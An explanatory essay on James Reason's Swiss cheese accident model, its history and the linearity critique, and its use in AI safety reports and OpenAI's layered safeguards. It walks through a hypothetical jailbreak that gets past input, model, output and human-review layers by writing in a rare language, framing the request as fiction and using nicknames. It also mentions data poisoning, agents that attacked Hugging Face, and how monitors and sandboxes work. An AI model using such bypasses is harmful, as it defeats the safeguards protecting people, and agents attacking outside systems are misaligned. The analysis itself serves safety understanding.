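# The Swiss cheese model in AI safety and the criticism that it treats accidents as linear

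## What the Swiss cheese model says and where it came from

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems with several protections against them. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it between the late 1980s and 2000 with help from a nuclear engineer and an air accident investigator. In the model, each protection is a slice of Swiss cheese. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice normally meets solid cheese in the next, and harm follows only when the holes in all the slices line up. Investigators in transport, energy and health care have used the model for decades, and AI companies and researchers now use it to explain why they put several imperfect safeguards around one system. Some safety scientists object that it makes an accident look like a one-way sequence.

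### One harmful request and four safeguards

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot for help making a poison. The company has four safeguards between that request and a usable answer. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system.

The request first reaches an input filter. This is typically a small classifier, a program that scores a text for how likely it is to be harmful, and the filter blocks any request that scores above a set threshold. Behind it is the language model itself, which has had refusal training: the developer gave it many harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusted it until it declined such requests without outside help. An output filter then scores the answer before the user sees it, so it can stop a harmful text even where the request looked innocent. Finally, a human reviewer reads the answers that the company holds back for checking. (In a live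 chat service the review might well come after the answer has gone out, when the reviewer can do little more than close the account. Here the answer waits, so that the reviewer counts as a barrier.)

Now suppose that the user writes in a language with few speakers and presents the request as a scene for a novel. The input filter, trained mostly on English text, gives it a low score. The language model treats the request as fiction and writes the scene, including a working recipe. The output filter searches for the names of dangerous substances but misses them because the characters use nicknames. The reviewer, who has forty seconds for each case, skims the page of dialogue and releases it.

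In the model's terms, each of the four safeguards is a slice, or layer, of the stack. A hole is a condition in which a layer fails to stop a hazard, such as the input filter's weakness in one language. The trajectory, usually drawn as an arrow, is the hazard's path through the holes to the loss. None of the four holes would have done harm alone. For instance, if the recipe had named the substances plainly, the output filter would have stopped it.

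*Human error* (Reason, 2000), the British Medical Journal article that made the model famous, adds that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving, which a still drawing cannot show. A new version of the language model may close one hole and open another, and a reviewer who is alert at nine may be tired at five. The holes therefore line up only for a moment, and a stack with serious weaknesses can go a long time without an accident. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm when they align by chance. This description fits the chatbot less well than a hospital, because a user who wants the recipe can try fifty wordings and keep the one that works, whereas nobody on a ward is trying to make the holes line up.

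### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system: a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a breach of procedure. Its effect on the defences is immediate and usually short-lived. The reviewer who releases the recipe commits an active failure. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, procedure writers or managers created earlier. It can lie dormant for years before it combines with an active failure and local circumstances to allow an accident.

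Latent conditions cause harm in two ways. They can create working conditions that provoke errors, such as understaffing or the time pressure from the forty-second limit. They can also leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as the untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures that Reason mentions. The decision to train the chatbot's input filter mostly on English created a weakness of this kind. These decisions were not necessarily mistakes. The time limit may have been the only way to get through the day's cases, and covering English first may have been the fastest way to protect most users.

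Reason wrote against what he called the person approach, which explains accidents by the forgetfulness, carelessness or weak motivation of the people closest to them and responds with discipline, retraining and more procedures. His alternative, the system approach, assumes that people will err even in the best organisations and asks how and why the defences failed. He pointed to aviation maintenance, where some 90% of quality lapses were found to be blameless. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one but which keep coming until someone drains the swamp. If the company dismissed the reviewer, the next one would work under the same conditions. Giving the next reviewer three minutes for each case would address one of the latent conditions, and the company could have done this before anything went wrong. This matters in the model because latent conditions can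 be inspected in advance, while the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

The definitions fit people better than software. Reason uses "unsafe act" to mean something a person does, so in the chatbot's stack only the reviewer can commit an active failure. An analyst could stretch the term to cover the language model that took a request for a recipe as a request for fiction, treating the model as a kind of operator. Or the analyst could class the model's error as a hole that earlier training decisions had left open, which keeps attention on the developer and is probably closer to Reason's purpose.

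Reason's main example of active failures also doesn't fit the drawing neatly. At Chernobyl, the operators violated plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems, so the same people removed several layers of defence in one episode. In the drawing, an accident passes through holes that happen to line up. Reason's terms still cover the case well enough, since the operators' acts had a long history in the design and management of the plant. But a reader who knew only the drawing would not expect one cause to affect so many layers.

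### From resident pathogens to cheese

Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, reconstructed the model's history from Reason's publications and from conversations with him and his collaborator John Wreathall. They found that a decade of other drawings preceded the Swiss cheese image.

Reason first studied motion sickness and disorientation, the subject of his 1967 thesis. He became interested in error one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot while making tea and feeding his cat. He made the slip because he was doing two similar things at once in the same place. He began recording his everyday errors, involved his wife and students in the work, and later sorted unsafe acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and deliberate violations.

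Disasters then led Reason to shift his attention from the mind to the organisation. The reports on Bhopal (1984), Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger (both 1986) and other accidents of the decade described much more than operators' mistakes. Sociologists had already developed similar ideas. Barry Turner had written that disasters incubate for a long time before they break out, and Charles Perrow that accidents are a normal product of some technologies. Larouzee and Le Coze think Reason may have developed his idea of "resident pathogens" from Turner's incubation period.

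That metaphor appeared in a paper for a World Bank workshop in 1988. Reason had spent two years as a medical student, and he compared industrial accidents to cancer or heart disease, which come from a combination of factors, each necessary and none sufficient. Weaknesses sit in an organisation as pathogens sit in a body. He drew several hypotheses from the comparison:

- The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely an accident becomes.
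- A more complex system can contain more of them, though a simple system with poor defences may still be more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences.
- The higher a person's place in the hierarchy, the greater that person's potential to create pathogens.
- People can find pathogens before an accident, as a doctor judges health from a few measurements such as pulse and blood pressure.

At this stage Reason wrote of latent "errors". Wreathall later persuaded him to use "conditions" instead, arguing that a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

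The drawing is slightly older than the 1988 paper. Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, had met Reason in 1981 at one of a series of conferences on human error that followed the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. They made the first sketch on a paper napkin in a pub one evening in 1987. Reason was struggling with his book *Human Error* (1990) and felt that he couldn't explain what went wrong without an account of what ought to go right. Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes and Reason put in the holes.

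Wreathall contributed a picture of a healthy organisation, and Reason added the ways it could fail. *From theory to practice*, an earlier study that drew on 2014 interviews with both men, therefore treats the model as a joint product rather than a psychologist's theory that industry adopted.

In the early 1990s, Rob Lee, who headed the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese because one of the drawings in the 1990 book had round holes. A 1995 book on aviation by Reason, Lee and two colleagues made partial use of the analogy. Reason adopted it fully in 2000 in an article for the British Medical Journal. Its readers were doctors, who knew less about the study of human error than people in aviation or nuclear power did, and he gave them a simplified version.

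### What the successive drawings show

The planes in the 1990 drawings stood for the parts of any organisation that produces something: the senior decision-makers and designers; the line managers in departments such as maintenance and training; the preconditions for work, such as equipment and trained staff; the productive work itself; and, last, the defences. The arrow ran from management to the accident, showing how a decision on staffing or maintenance could lead to an operator's error that the defences failed to stop.

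Reason changed the drawing again while he worked on Tripod, a safety method that Shell funded. Accident reports had convinced him that a catastrophe could occur without any unsafe act by front-line staff. A 1993 version therefore has a separate arrow along the bottom that runs directly from management decisions to the barriers. In the chatbot example, this arrow would represent the decision about the input filter's training text, which could contribute to an accident even if no employee made an error that day.

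The 1995 version of the model differs most from the Swiss cheese picture. It reads from top to bottom and shows two routes to failure, one through human error and one through the barriers. It distinguishes an organisation's culture, which is fairly stable and depends on decisions at the top, from the climate of a particular workplace, which can change quickly. It defines an accident as a loss of control over risks, and its two-headed arrows represent feedback between parts of the organisation. Larouzee and Le Coze consider it plainly systemic, meaning that it treats accidents as the result of interactions among the parts. They know of no later publication that used it, and they do not know why Reason stopped using it.

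In 1997 Reason reduced the horizontal part to three elements: hazards, defences and losses. Below them he placed a triangle of the factors that can weaken defences, arranged by their distance from the accident. He dropped the separate planes for management and production because he had come to think that the protective parts of a system are often hard to separate from the productive ones. A pilot, for example, both flies the aircraft and keeps it safe. Similarly, in a language model with refusal training, the same learned parameters produce both the useful answers and the refusals.

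The 2000 drawing keeps the slices, the holes and the arrow, but its only labels are "Hazards" and "Losses". It omits the organisational levels, the direct path from management to the barriers, the triangle and the two-headed arrows. The article still explains active failures and latent conditions at length, but the drawing does not distinguish between them. The reviewer's forty-second limit, for example, has a place in the earlier drawings but not in this one. A version with fuller labels came out in 2001.

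| Drawing | Layout and direction | Where the forty-second limit belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Planes in perspective, left to right | A hole in the plane for line management |
| 1993 | Flat, left to right, with an extra arrow below | On the path from management to the reviewer's error |
| 1995 | Flat, top to bottom, with two-headed arrows | Among the organisational processes |
| 1997 | Flat, with a triangle under the defences | In the triangle, at some distance from the accident |
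| 2000 | Slices in perspective, right to left | Nowhere, except as an unexplained hole in the reviewer's slice |

Much of the later disagreement over whether the model is linear depends on which of these drawings a writer has in mind. As far as Larouzee and Le Coze could find, the critics of the 2000s wrote only about the last drawing.

### The model and defence in depth

Defence in depth is older than Reason's model. It is the principle of using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Armies placed lines of defence one behind another so that an enemy who broke through the front still met resistance, and nuclear engineers adapted the idea for reactors. A plant might have a condenser to cool the reactor, automatic systems that respond to pressure and temperature, and a strong enclosure around all of it.

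Defence in depth is advice to designers, whereas the Swiss cheese model describes how losses happen, including the part played by things no designer would call a protection, such as budgets, shift patterns and the choice of training data. A company that adds a second output filter to its chatbot is following defence in depth. An investigator who asks why both filters missed the same nicknames, and finds that one hurried team built both from the same word list, is using Reason's model. The advice can be sound even if the description is poor, and vice versa.

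A particular design can be judged by whether its extra layers reduced harm enough to justify their cost, but Reason did not claim that his model could be tested in a comparable way. In a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which he wrote with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès, he acknowledged that no crucial experiment could refute it. He added, in the passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, that he had never meant it as a scientific model of that sort.

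Readers understandably merge the model with defence in depth. The planes on the napkin came out of Wreathall's nuclear background, and one of the 1990 drawings includes the words "defence in depth". Kjellén and Albrechtsen (2017), in *Accident theory and models*, even say that the model originally illustrated layers of barriers based on that principle. They add that "barrier" at first meant something that interrupts a transfer of energy, and that later users widened it to almost any measure against accidents. The 1997 version had already reduced the planes to defences, and the 2000 drawing also dropped the triangle that still stood for the organisation's influence on them, so the drawing now looks like a design for a stack of barriers.

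Short explanations describe the model as it is drawn. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the United States agency for health care quality, defines each slice as a safety barrier or precaution against a particular hazard. In its example, the hazard is surgery on the wrong side of the body, and the slices include a rule for marking sides on scans and a check of the marked site in the operating room. This is a fair introduction, and people in AI safety need this reading when they argue for several safeguards instead of one. However, the entry barely covers who decided how much time the surgical team would have for the check.

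Perneger's survey suggests that even regular users of the picture understand only part of the model. He showed the drawing without its labels to health professionals who felt comfortable with it and asked what the elements meant. Most correctly said that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure. But only about half read the arrow as a path towards harm, while the others thought it led to an error, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. When asked how to make the system safer, most agreed with fixing a hole, and few chose to add a barrier. This is a little surprising, since adding a barrier is the lesson AI developers most often take from the picture.

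## How AI safety documents use the picture

Developers layer safeguards because every one they know how to build sometimes fails. The alternative is to keep looking for a single safeguard that hardly ever fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this search the "unitary model of AI safety" and argues that defence in depth is better. The Swiss cheese picture came into AI safety documents mainly to illustrate the argument for defence in depth.

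### From one reliable technique to several

A company that applied the unitary model to its chatbot would focus on refusal training. It might keep the filters and the reviewer at first, but would expect to drop them once the training was good enough.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers a case where safety depends on one technique with a 0.01 probability of failure. A company could accept that probability for a rude answer but not for a catastrophe. The paper argues against the unitary model, which relies on a single technique, because no single technique guarantees the much higher level of safety that a catastrophic risk demands. A second technique can reduce the risk, but how much depends on how often the two fail together.

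There is strong evidence that no single technique is good enough. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that governments began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It summarizes 17 technical safeguards and gives a limitation for each. Training a model on human ratings can teach it to flatter the people who rate it. Adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to resist, needs specific examples of each way the model can fail. Filters need extra computing power and fail against some attacks, and people who oversee an AI system tend to trust it more than they should. The list of known attacks includes the one from the chatbot example, a harmful request in a language that is rare in the training text. Many leading models now resist most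 of the attacks on that list.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the series, describes a project that invited the public to try prompt injection, which means giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. The update also reports developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, which showed attacks succeeding less often, but an attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time.

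The forerunner of the series, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), gave a different reason for using several safeguards. It pointed out that general-purpose AI changes quickly, serves many purposes and is hard to inspect, so developers struggle to assess its risks. A company in that position can't tell in advance which of its safeguards is weak and which is strong, so it makes sense to rely on several even if one happens to be excellent.

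Both reasons show that one safeguard is not enough, but they don't show that several are. A developer could stack five weak safeguards and still have a weak system, particularly if the same requests defeat all five. The change was still reasonable, because developers have to protect today's systems with existing techniques, and stacking safeguards doesn't stop anyone from looking for better ones. OpenAI does both. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its statement of principles, lists defence in depth next to a search for "methods that scale", meaning safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable.

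### The international reports and the word "independent"

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for a wide audience from the Center for AI Safety, used the Swiss cheese picture before the international series began. Its slices include safety culture and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The survey sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, competition between developers, organisational accidents and AI systems that escape control. Its summary recommends "multiple layers of defense", audits and better information security for organisational accidents. For malicious use it recommends other measures, such as restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. At this stage the layers were a remedy for accidents inside companies, which is close to Reason's original purpose.

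The 2024 interim report applied the idea more broadly. Under the label "Swiss-cheese" model, it advised against relying on any single line of defence against the risks of general-purpose AI. It suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one failed, others would still be effective. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept this sentence almost unchanged but used "defence in depth" as the main name and gave the Swiss cheese model as an alternative. It added the medical example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections substantially although none of them works every time.

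Layers can be both "independent and overlapping." They overlap when they cover the same hazard, as an input filter and refusal training both cover requests for poison. They are independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The chatbot company would want both properties. It could check overlap fairly easily by listing the hazards each safeguard is meant to stop. Independence is harder to check, since the company has to know which requests get past the first safeguard and then measure how the second handles them.

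The infection example shows that imperfect measures can add up, but it leaves open whether AI safeguards fail independently or from a shared cause. A mask and a vaccine work by different mechanisms, and a virus that gets through a badly fitted mask has no special advantage against antibodies, so the two are good candidates for independence. But a person who distrusts the health authorities may refuse both, and then a single attitude removes two layers at once.

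The international reports mostly recommend making layers independent, whereas safety scientists often object that the Swiss cheese model assumes they already are. The reports say that independent layers "may be advisable", or that defence in depth means creating them, and a developer can read this as a design requirement. Independence becomes an assumption only when someone points to an existing set of layers and concludes that the next one will hold because the last one failed by chance.

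In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues published a Swiss cheese diagram in the *Second Key Update*. Its four slices are training interventions, deployment interventions, post-deployment monitoring and societal resilience. An arrow labelled "event trajectory" runs between "risk threats" and a "harm event", and a hole is labelled "vulnerability in defence layer". According to the caption, all current techniques for managing AI risk are flawed, but layering them can give much stronger protection. The introductory paragraph omits the word "independent". It describes safeguards "in sequence" and claims only that if one fails, the others "may still succeed". This is more cautious than the earlier claim that the others will still be effective, and the evidence supports it better.

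The word "independent" returned in the 2026 edition, which also has a Swiss cheese diagram. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures and speak of "layers of independent safeguards". A table in the same chapter repeats the "independent and overlapping" wording from 2024. They don't explain why they dropped the cautious version after three months. They probably carried the older definition forward without meaning to strengthen the claim.

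Both editions were more careful about which risks the layers can address. The January 2025 edition warned that developers would probably need more than defence in depth, which concentrates on accidents and malfunctions. The 2026 edition adds malicious use to what the layers can address, but says they are likely to do less about "systemic risks", meaning effects on society at large, such as changes in the labour market. (The term is unrelated to systemic accident models.) A filter can stop a model from giving out a dangerous recipe, but it is hard to say what a filter would stop in a gradual loss of jobs, where no single answer from the model does the damage.

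### What order the slices are in

The 2025 diagram shows training, deployment and monitoring in the order a developer does them. A hazard may meet the safeguards in a different order. In the chatbot example, the request meets the input filter (a deployment measure), then the model's training, then the output filter (another deployment measure).

The order shown in the diagram fits some attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that an attacker who inserts as few as 250 malicious documents into a model's training data can make the model misbehave in response to particular prompts. If no one removes the documents during training, a filter might still catch the misbehavior at deployment.

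The last two slices, post-deployment monitoring and societal resilience, fit the diagram less well. The example given for monitoring is the watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies AI-generated content. A watermark can help an investigator trace a forged video but can't stop anyone from making it. The update defines societal resilience to include the ability to recover from harm, yet the diagram places the harm event after that slice. The word "layer" therefore covers measures that block a hazard, reveal it or limit the damage afterwards, so a developer who counts four layers may have only two that can prevent the harm.

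Sometimes a layer is missing altogether. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose learned parameters the developer has published, and run it without the developer's oversight or filters. For a user who leaves out the filters, the deployment slice is gone, however few holes it had.

### What developers call their layers

In its statement of principles, OpenAI takes its idea of layers from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles and does not mention the Swiss cheese model. Four of its layers are kinds of training, which teach models to adhere to safety values, deal with conflicting instructions from different sources, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist attacks. OpenAI adds monitoring, information security and open-source intelligence around the model. It writes that all of these defences would have to fail for a safety incident to occur.

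That sentence describes the aim of the stack but may not describe its parts accurately, because the four kinds of training all act on the same parameters. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a framework for enforcing policies on generative AI, says practitioners commonly believe they have followed the Swiss cheese model when they have only one layer with a large hole, which the paper compares to a doughnut. Further training can shrink the hole, but the result, which the paper calls a doughnut with sprinkles, is still a single layer. The paper also advises developers not to use a model to guard itself, since an attack that fooled the model once may fool it again.

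By this standard, OpenAI's four kinds of training count as one slice. That is perhaps too strict, because training on conflicting instructions could stop an attack that the training in values had missed. But there is evidence that a change to a model can have effects well beyond its purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers had trained them further to write insecure code. A similar change could weaken several of OpenAI's training layers at once, but it would not alter a separate output filter.

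In July 2026, after incidents with a model built to work on long tasks, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth and "trajectory-level monitoring". "Trajectory" here means the model's sequence of actions and is unrelated to Reason's arrow. The monitor assesses what outcome a series of steps is working towards, because each step can look permissible even when the whole series does not. In the Swiss cheese drawing, a layer meets a hazard once and either stops it or lets it through. A monitor that follows a long task has many chances to stop a hazard, and its assessment of each step depends on the earlier steps.

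In August, after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI described monitoring, alignment and security as "three reinforcing safeguards", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend, makes harmful actions less likely. Security measures limit what the model can reach, and monitoring detects trouble so that people can respond. Monitoring also has its own layers. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model writes in, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert about a critical security boundary can't be dismissed as false within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

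"Reinforcing" describes safeguards like these better than "independent" does, but it also raises a problem. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the guard and the model it guards were trained similarly, they may share weaknesses, and the advice against letting a model guard itself would then also apply to using a similar model as the guard.

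The most detailed proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, followed in September. It proposes writing a safety case before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A safety case is a structured document that gives a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

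The proposal has three technical parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out:

- Alignment training, the "first line of defence", avoids rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks.
- Containment keeps the model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which developers repeatedly attack in order to find gaps.
- Monitoring watches for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause a run automatically.

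One of OpenAI's guidelines is to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. If the graders saw this reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the monitors that read the same reasoning would miss signs of trouble. The guideline goes beyond stacking layers because it protects one layer from the effects of another, which a Swiss cheese drawing would not suggest.

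OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the approach from training to release, with four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and controls on the wider system after release. It also gives the layers different jobs, so that when one fails, the others may prevent the harm, limit its consequences or alert staff. This explains what a layer does more clearly than the international diagram does.

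*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* cites a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to technical safety, as part of the same shift towards defence in depth.

| Source | Date | Layers | Name for the approach | How the layers relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* | 2024 | Lines of defence in general | Swiss cheese model of defence in depth | "Independent and overlapping" |
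| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025 | Controls on the model and on its surroundings | Defence in depth, also Swiss cheese | "Independent and overlapping" |
| Bengio and colleagues | November 2025 | Training, deployment, monitoring, societal resilience | Defence in depth, with a Swiss cheese diagram | "In sequence" |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Technical, organisational and societal measures | Defence in depth, with a Swiss cheese diagram | "Independent" |
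| OpenAI, statement of principles | Undated | Four kinds of training, monitoring, intelligence, information security | Defence in depth | All must fail before an incident occurs |
| Help Net Security on OpenAI | August 2026 | Monitoring, alignment, security | Three safeguards | "Reinforcing" |
| The Indian Express on OpenAI | September 2026 | Alignment training, containment, monitoring | Guidelines towards safety cases | Graders must not see the model's reasoning |
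| OpenAI, on training and deployment | 2026 | Alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards, monitoring | Defence in depth | Less dependence on any single safeguard |

### Whether the picture is the default

Defence in depth has become the normal way to describe protection against AI risks. The 2026 international report notes that several developers' safety frameworks refer to it, and OpenAI has referred to it repeatedly. There is weaker evidence that the Swiss cheese picture itself has become standard.

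The international reports are the most prominent documents to use the picture, but they form one series under one chair, and their writers reuse each other's sentences. The "independent and overlapping" definition appears in the 2024, January 2025 and 2026 reports, but this is one formulation repeated rather than three separate judgements that the picture suits AI. The series has a wide audience, and its diagram has drawn attention elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article about the series, reprinted the diagram's caption.

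*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the Swiss cheese model as aviation's version of an idea that chemical engineers call layers of protection and biosecurity specialists call a "web of prevention". The paper borrows mainly from nuclear safety and cybersecurity. It also raises the question of how an organisation should decide which layers to build and whether they cover enough of the risks, which can't be worked out from the Swiss cheese drawing. Shamsujjoha and colleagues (2024) used the model more directly, as the basis for a reference architecture for AI agents' guardrails.

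The Swiss cheese picture is the best-known illustration of layered safeguards, but the case for layering them doesn't depend on the picture. Evidence that OpenAI's sandbox and monitor fail together would weaken that case much more than a flaw in Reason's account of accidents would.

### What happened to the organisation

Reason's earlier drawings included managers, designers and working conditions on the path to the accident. AI safety documents mention some of these factors in their text but omit most of them from their diagrams.

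"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) still includes the organisation in its Swiss cheese diagram, as a slice called safety culture. This is an odd place for it, because a company that ignores unwelcome news will probably ignore what its red team finds. Showing culture as one slice among several implies that red teaming could make up for a poor culture. Reason's 1997 drawing shows the relationship better by putting organisational factors in a triangle beneath all the defences. The survey's text is closer to Reason's drawing than to its own diagram. It warns that organisations may fail to invest in safety research or may suppress internal concerns about risk, and either failing could weaken every other layer.

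By November 2025, the four slices represented stages in the product's life. None of their labels refers to the company that trains the model or distinguishes an active failure from a latent condition. If the chatbot company's managers had halved the testing period to meet a launch date, the diagram could show their decision only as a few extra holes, with no sign that the holes had the same cause.

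The 2026 edition restores the word "organisational" to its definition of defence in depth, and in the chapter around the diagram Bengio and colleagues discuss leadership, incentives, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also record the argument that developers' incentives fit badly with thorough risk assessment, a problem Reason would have called a latent condition. The chapter recommends looking at dependencies and interactions between the parts of a system, and names STPA, a hazard analysis method that grew out of a systemic accident model, as one way to do it. The text therefore covers much of what Reason wanted to explain and some of what his critics wanted instead, though the diagram shows neither.

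OpenAI's documents similarly present the layers as technical and list separately the arrangements that keep them working: an internal safety advisory group, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, on-call staff, operational guidelines and incident investigations. The September guidelines also recommend storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them. Investigators could then ask why two layers had the same weakness and who had decided how to build them.

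These documents also show the tension between production and protection that occupied Reason for years. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It acknowledged that the stricter security had brought significant costs and delays to its research. The pause gave the company time to improve its monitoring, containment and alignment work, so skipping it would have affected all three.

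## Is the model linear? The argument in safety science

Safety scientists have argued about the Swiss cheese model since the early 2000s, and their most common complaint is that it is linear. In a linear accident model, causes combine in one direction towards the accident, with no feedback between them. A systemic model includes feedback among the parts of the system. The label matters in practice because investigators tend to find the kinds of cause that their model includes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes this point about accident models in general and lists the Swiss cheese model as a "chain-of-event" model, alongside a 1930s theory that compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes. Reason himself still called his model systemic in 2008.

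### Hollnagel's three classes

Much of the argument goes back to a classification by Erik Hollnagel, who co-wrote the Eurocontrol report with Reason. In his 2004 book *Barriers and Accident Prevention*, which Larouzee and Le Coze summarise, Hollnagel sorted accident models by how they combine causes. The last column of this table applies his classes to the chatbot that let a poison recipe through.

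| Class | How causes combine | The chatbot accident, read this way |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear | Events follow one another in a set order | The user disguised the request, the filters missed it and the reviewer released the recipe |
| Complex linear, or "epidemiological" | Latent conditions and unsafe acts add up | English training text, a short word list and the forty-second limit combined with the reviewer's slip |
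| Systemic | Causes and effects act on one another over time | The reviewer's slips made the input filter worse, and the weaker filter led to more slips |

Hollnagel put the Swiss cheese model in the complex linear class, also called "epidemiological". The name suits the model, which grew out of Reason's comparison of accidents with disease. Hollnagel granted that the model moves attention from the individual to the organisation and its management. But he thought the arrow through the holes still implied linear causes, and that prevention still meant strengthening the defences.

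To see what the systemic class adds, suppose the chatbot company retrains its input filter every week on the reviewer's decisions. When the reviewer releases a disguised recipe, the filter learns to treat such text as harmless. It then flags fewer similar requests, and the company holds back fewer answers for checking. The managers see a shorter queue, conclude that the work has become easier and cut the time limit to thirty seconds, so the reviewer misses more. An investigator could correctly mark both holes on a Swiss cheese drawing as they were on the day of the accident and still not see that each had been widening the other for months.

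Larouzee and Le Coze object when other writers treat these classes as stages of evolution, each generation replacing the last. They prefer to compare models on several dimensions, since a model with more feedback is not automatically more relevant to its user.

### The criticisms by Leveson and Dekker

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further than Hollnagel, writing in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* that Reason had "reinvented the domino model". She had developed STAMP, a systemic model that explains accidents as inadequate control of a system. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), which Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University wrote for a volume in Reason's honour, is the most detailed reply and quotes Leveson at length.

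The domino model comes from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich labelled five dominoes in a row as social environment and ancestry, fault of the person, unsafe act or mechanical hazard, accident, and injury. When the first domino falls, it knocks down the rest. Leveson thought Reason had replaced the dominoes with slices and relabelled them as failed defences. She also wrote that his model assumes a single root cause, focuses on human error, discounts systemic factors and overlooks the possibility that an accident's foundations were laid years earlier. In an article from the same year as that criticism, which Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she added that the model assumes independent barriers and "some randomness" in whether the holes line up.

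Hopkins rejects all the charges in the book, and on most of them he is plainly right. The model is built around latent conditions, so it is hard to argue that it overlooks old decisions or stops at human error, and Reason's 1997 drawing has room for many organisational causes. The charges about dominoes and independence need more thought, partly because they conflict. In a row of dominoes each fall guarantees the next, so layers that behaved like dominoes could not also be independent. Leveson probably used "domino" loosely, for any account that puts events in a sequence and explains the accident only by the lack of barriers between them.

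Sidney Dekker, who directs a safety science laboratory at Griffith University, had a broader objection. According to Larouzee and Le Coze's summary of his 2006 report, he thought that a static view of an organisation encourages people to see accidents as linear. If they picture a system as separate subsystems, they check the quality of each one and neglect the whole. The chatbot company would be making this mistake if it tested its input filter on one set of requests and its output filter on another, but never sent an attack through the entire stack.

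In a tribute to Reason, Dekker repeats the objection in friendlier terms. He writes that the model treats organisations as machines made of components, layers and linkages, and mishaps as sequences of actions and reactions between a trigger and an outcome. In his view, it explains little about how latent failures build up.

The word "linear" therefore covers at least three claims about the model:

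- **Dominoes:** the failure of one layer brings about the failure of the next.
- **Independence:** the failure of one layer leaves the chance of another failure unchanged.
- **One-way path:** influence runs towards the loss, and nothing feeds back.

One criticism could apply to the model while another does not, so each should be checked separately against what Reason published in 1997 and 2000. Hopkins points out that the 1997 book contains two drawings of the model. The more detailed one, which is also on the cover, has a triangle of workplace and organisational factors under the defences. The simpler one shows only the slices, with some holes labelled as due to active failures and others as due to latent conditions. The 2000 drawing resembles the simpler one but lacks those labels.

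### Whether one failure topples the next

None of these versions works like a row of dominoes. Hopkins points out that when the first barrier fails in Reason's model, the second normally holds and interrupts the sequence. Reason made the same point in 2000 when he wrote that holes in any one slice do not normally cause a bad outcome.

Hopkins explains the difference with two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause inevitably produces its effect as long as nothing else changes, as the first domino's fall brings down the last. A necessary cause is one without which the effect would not have happened. Each fall in a row of dominoes is also necessary, because removing the middle domino would leave those after it standing. In the Swiss cheese model, each barrier failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. The reviewer's slip, for example, did not guarantee that the recipe would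 get out, since an output filter with a better word list would have blocked the answer before it reached the review queue.

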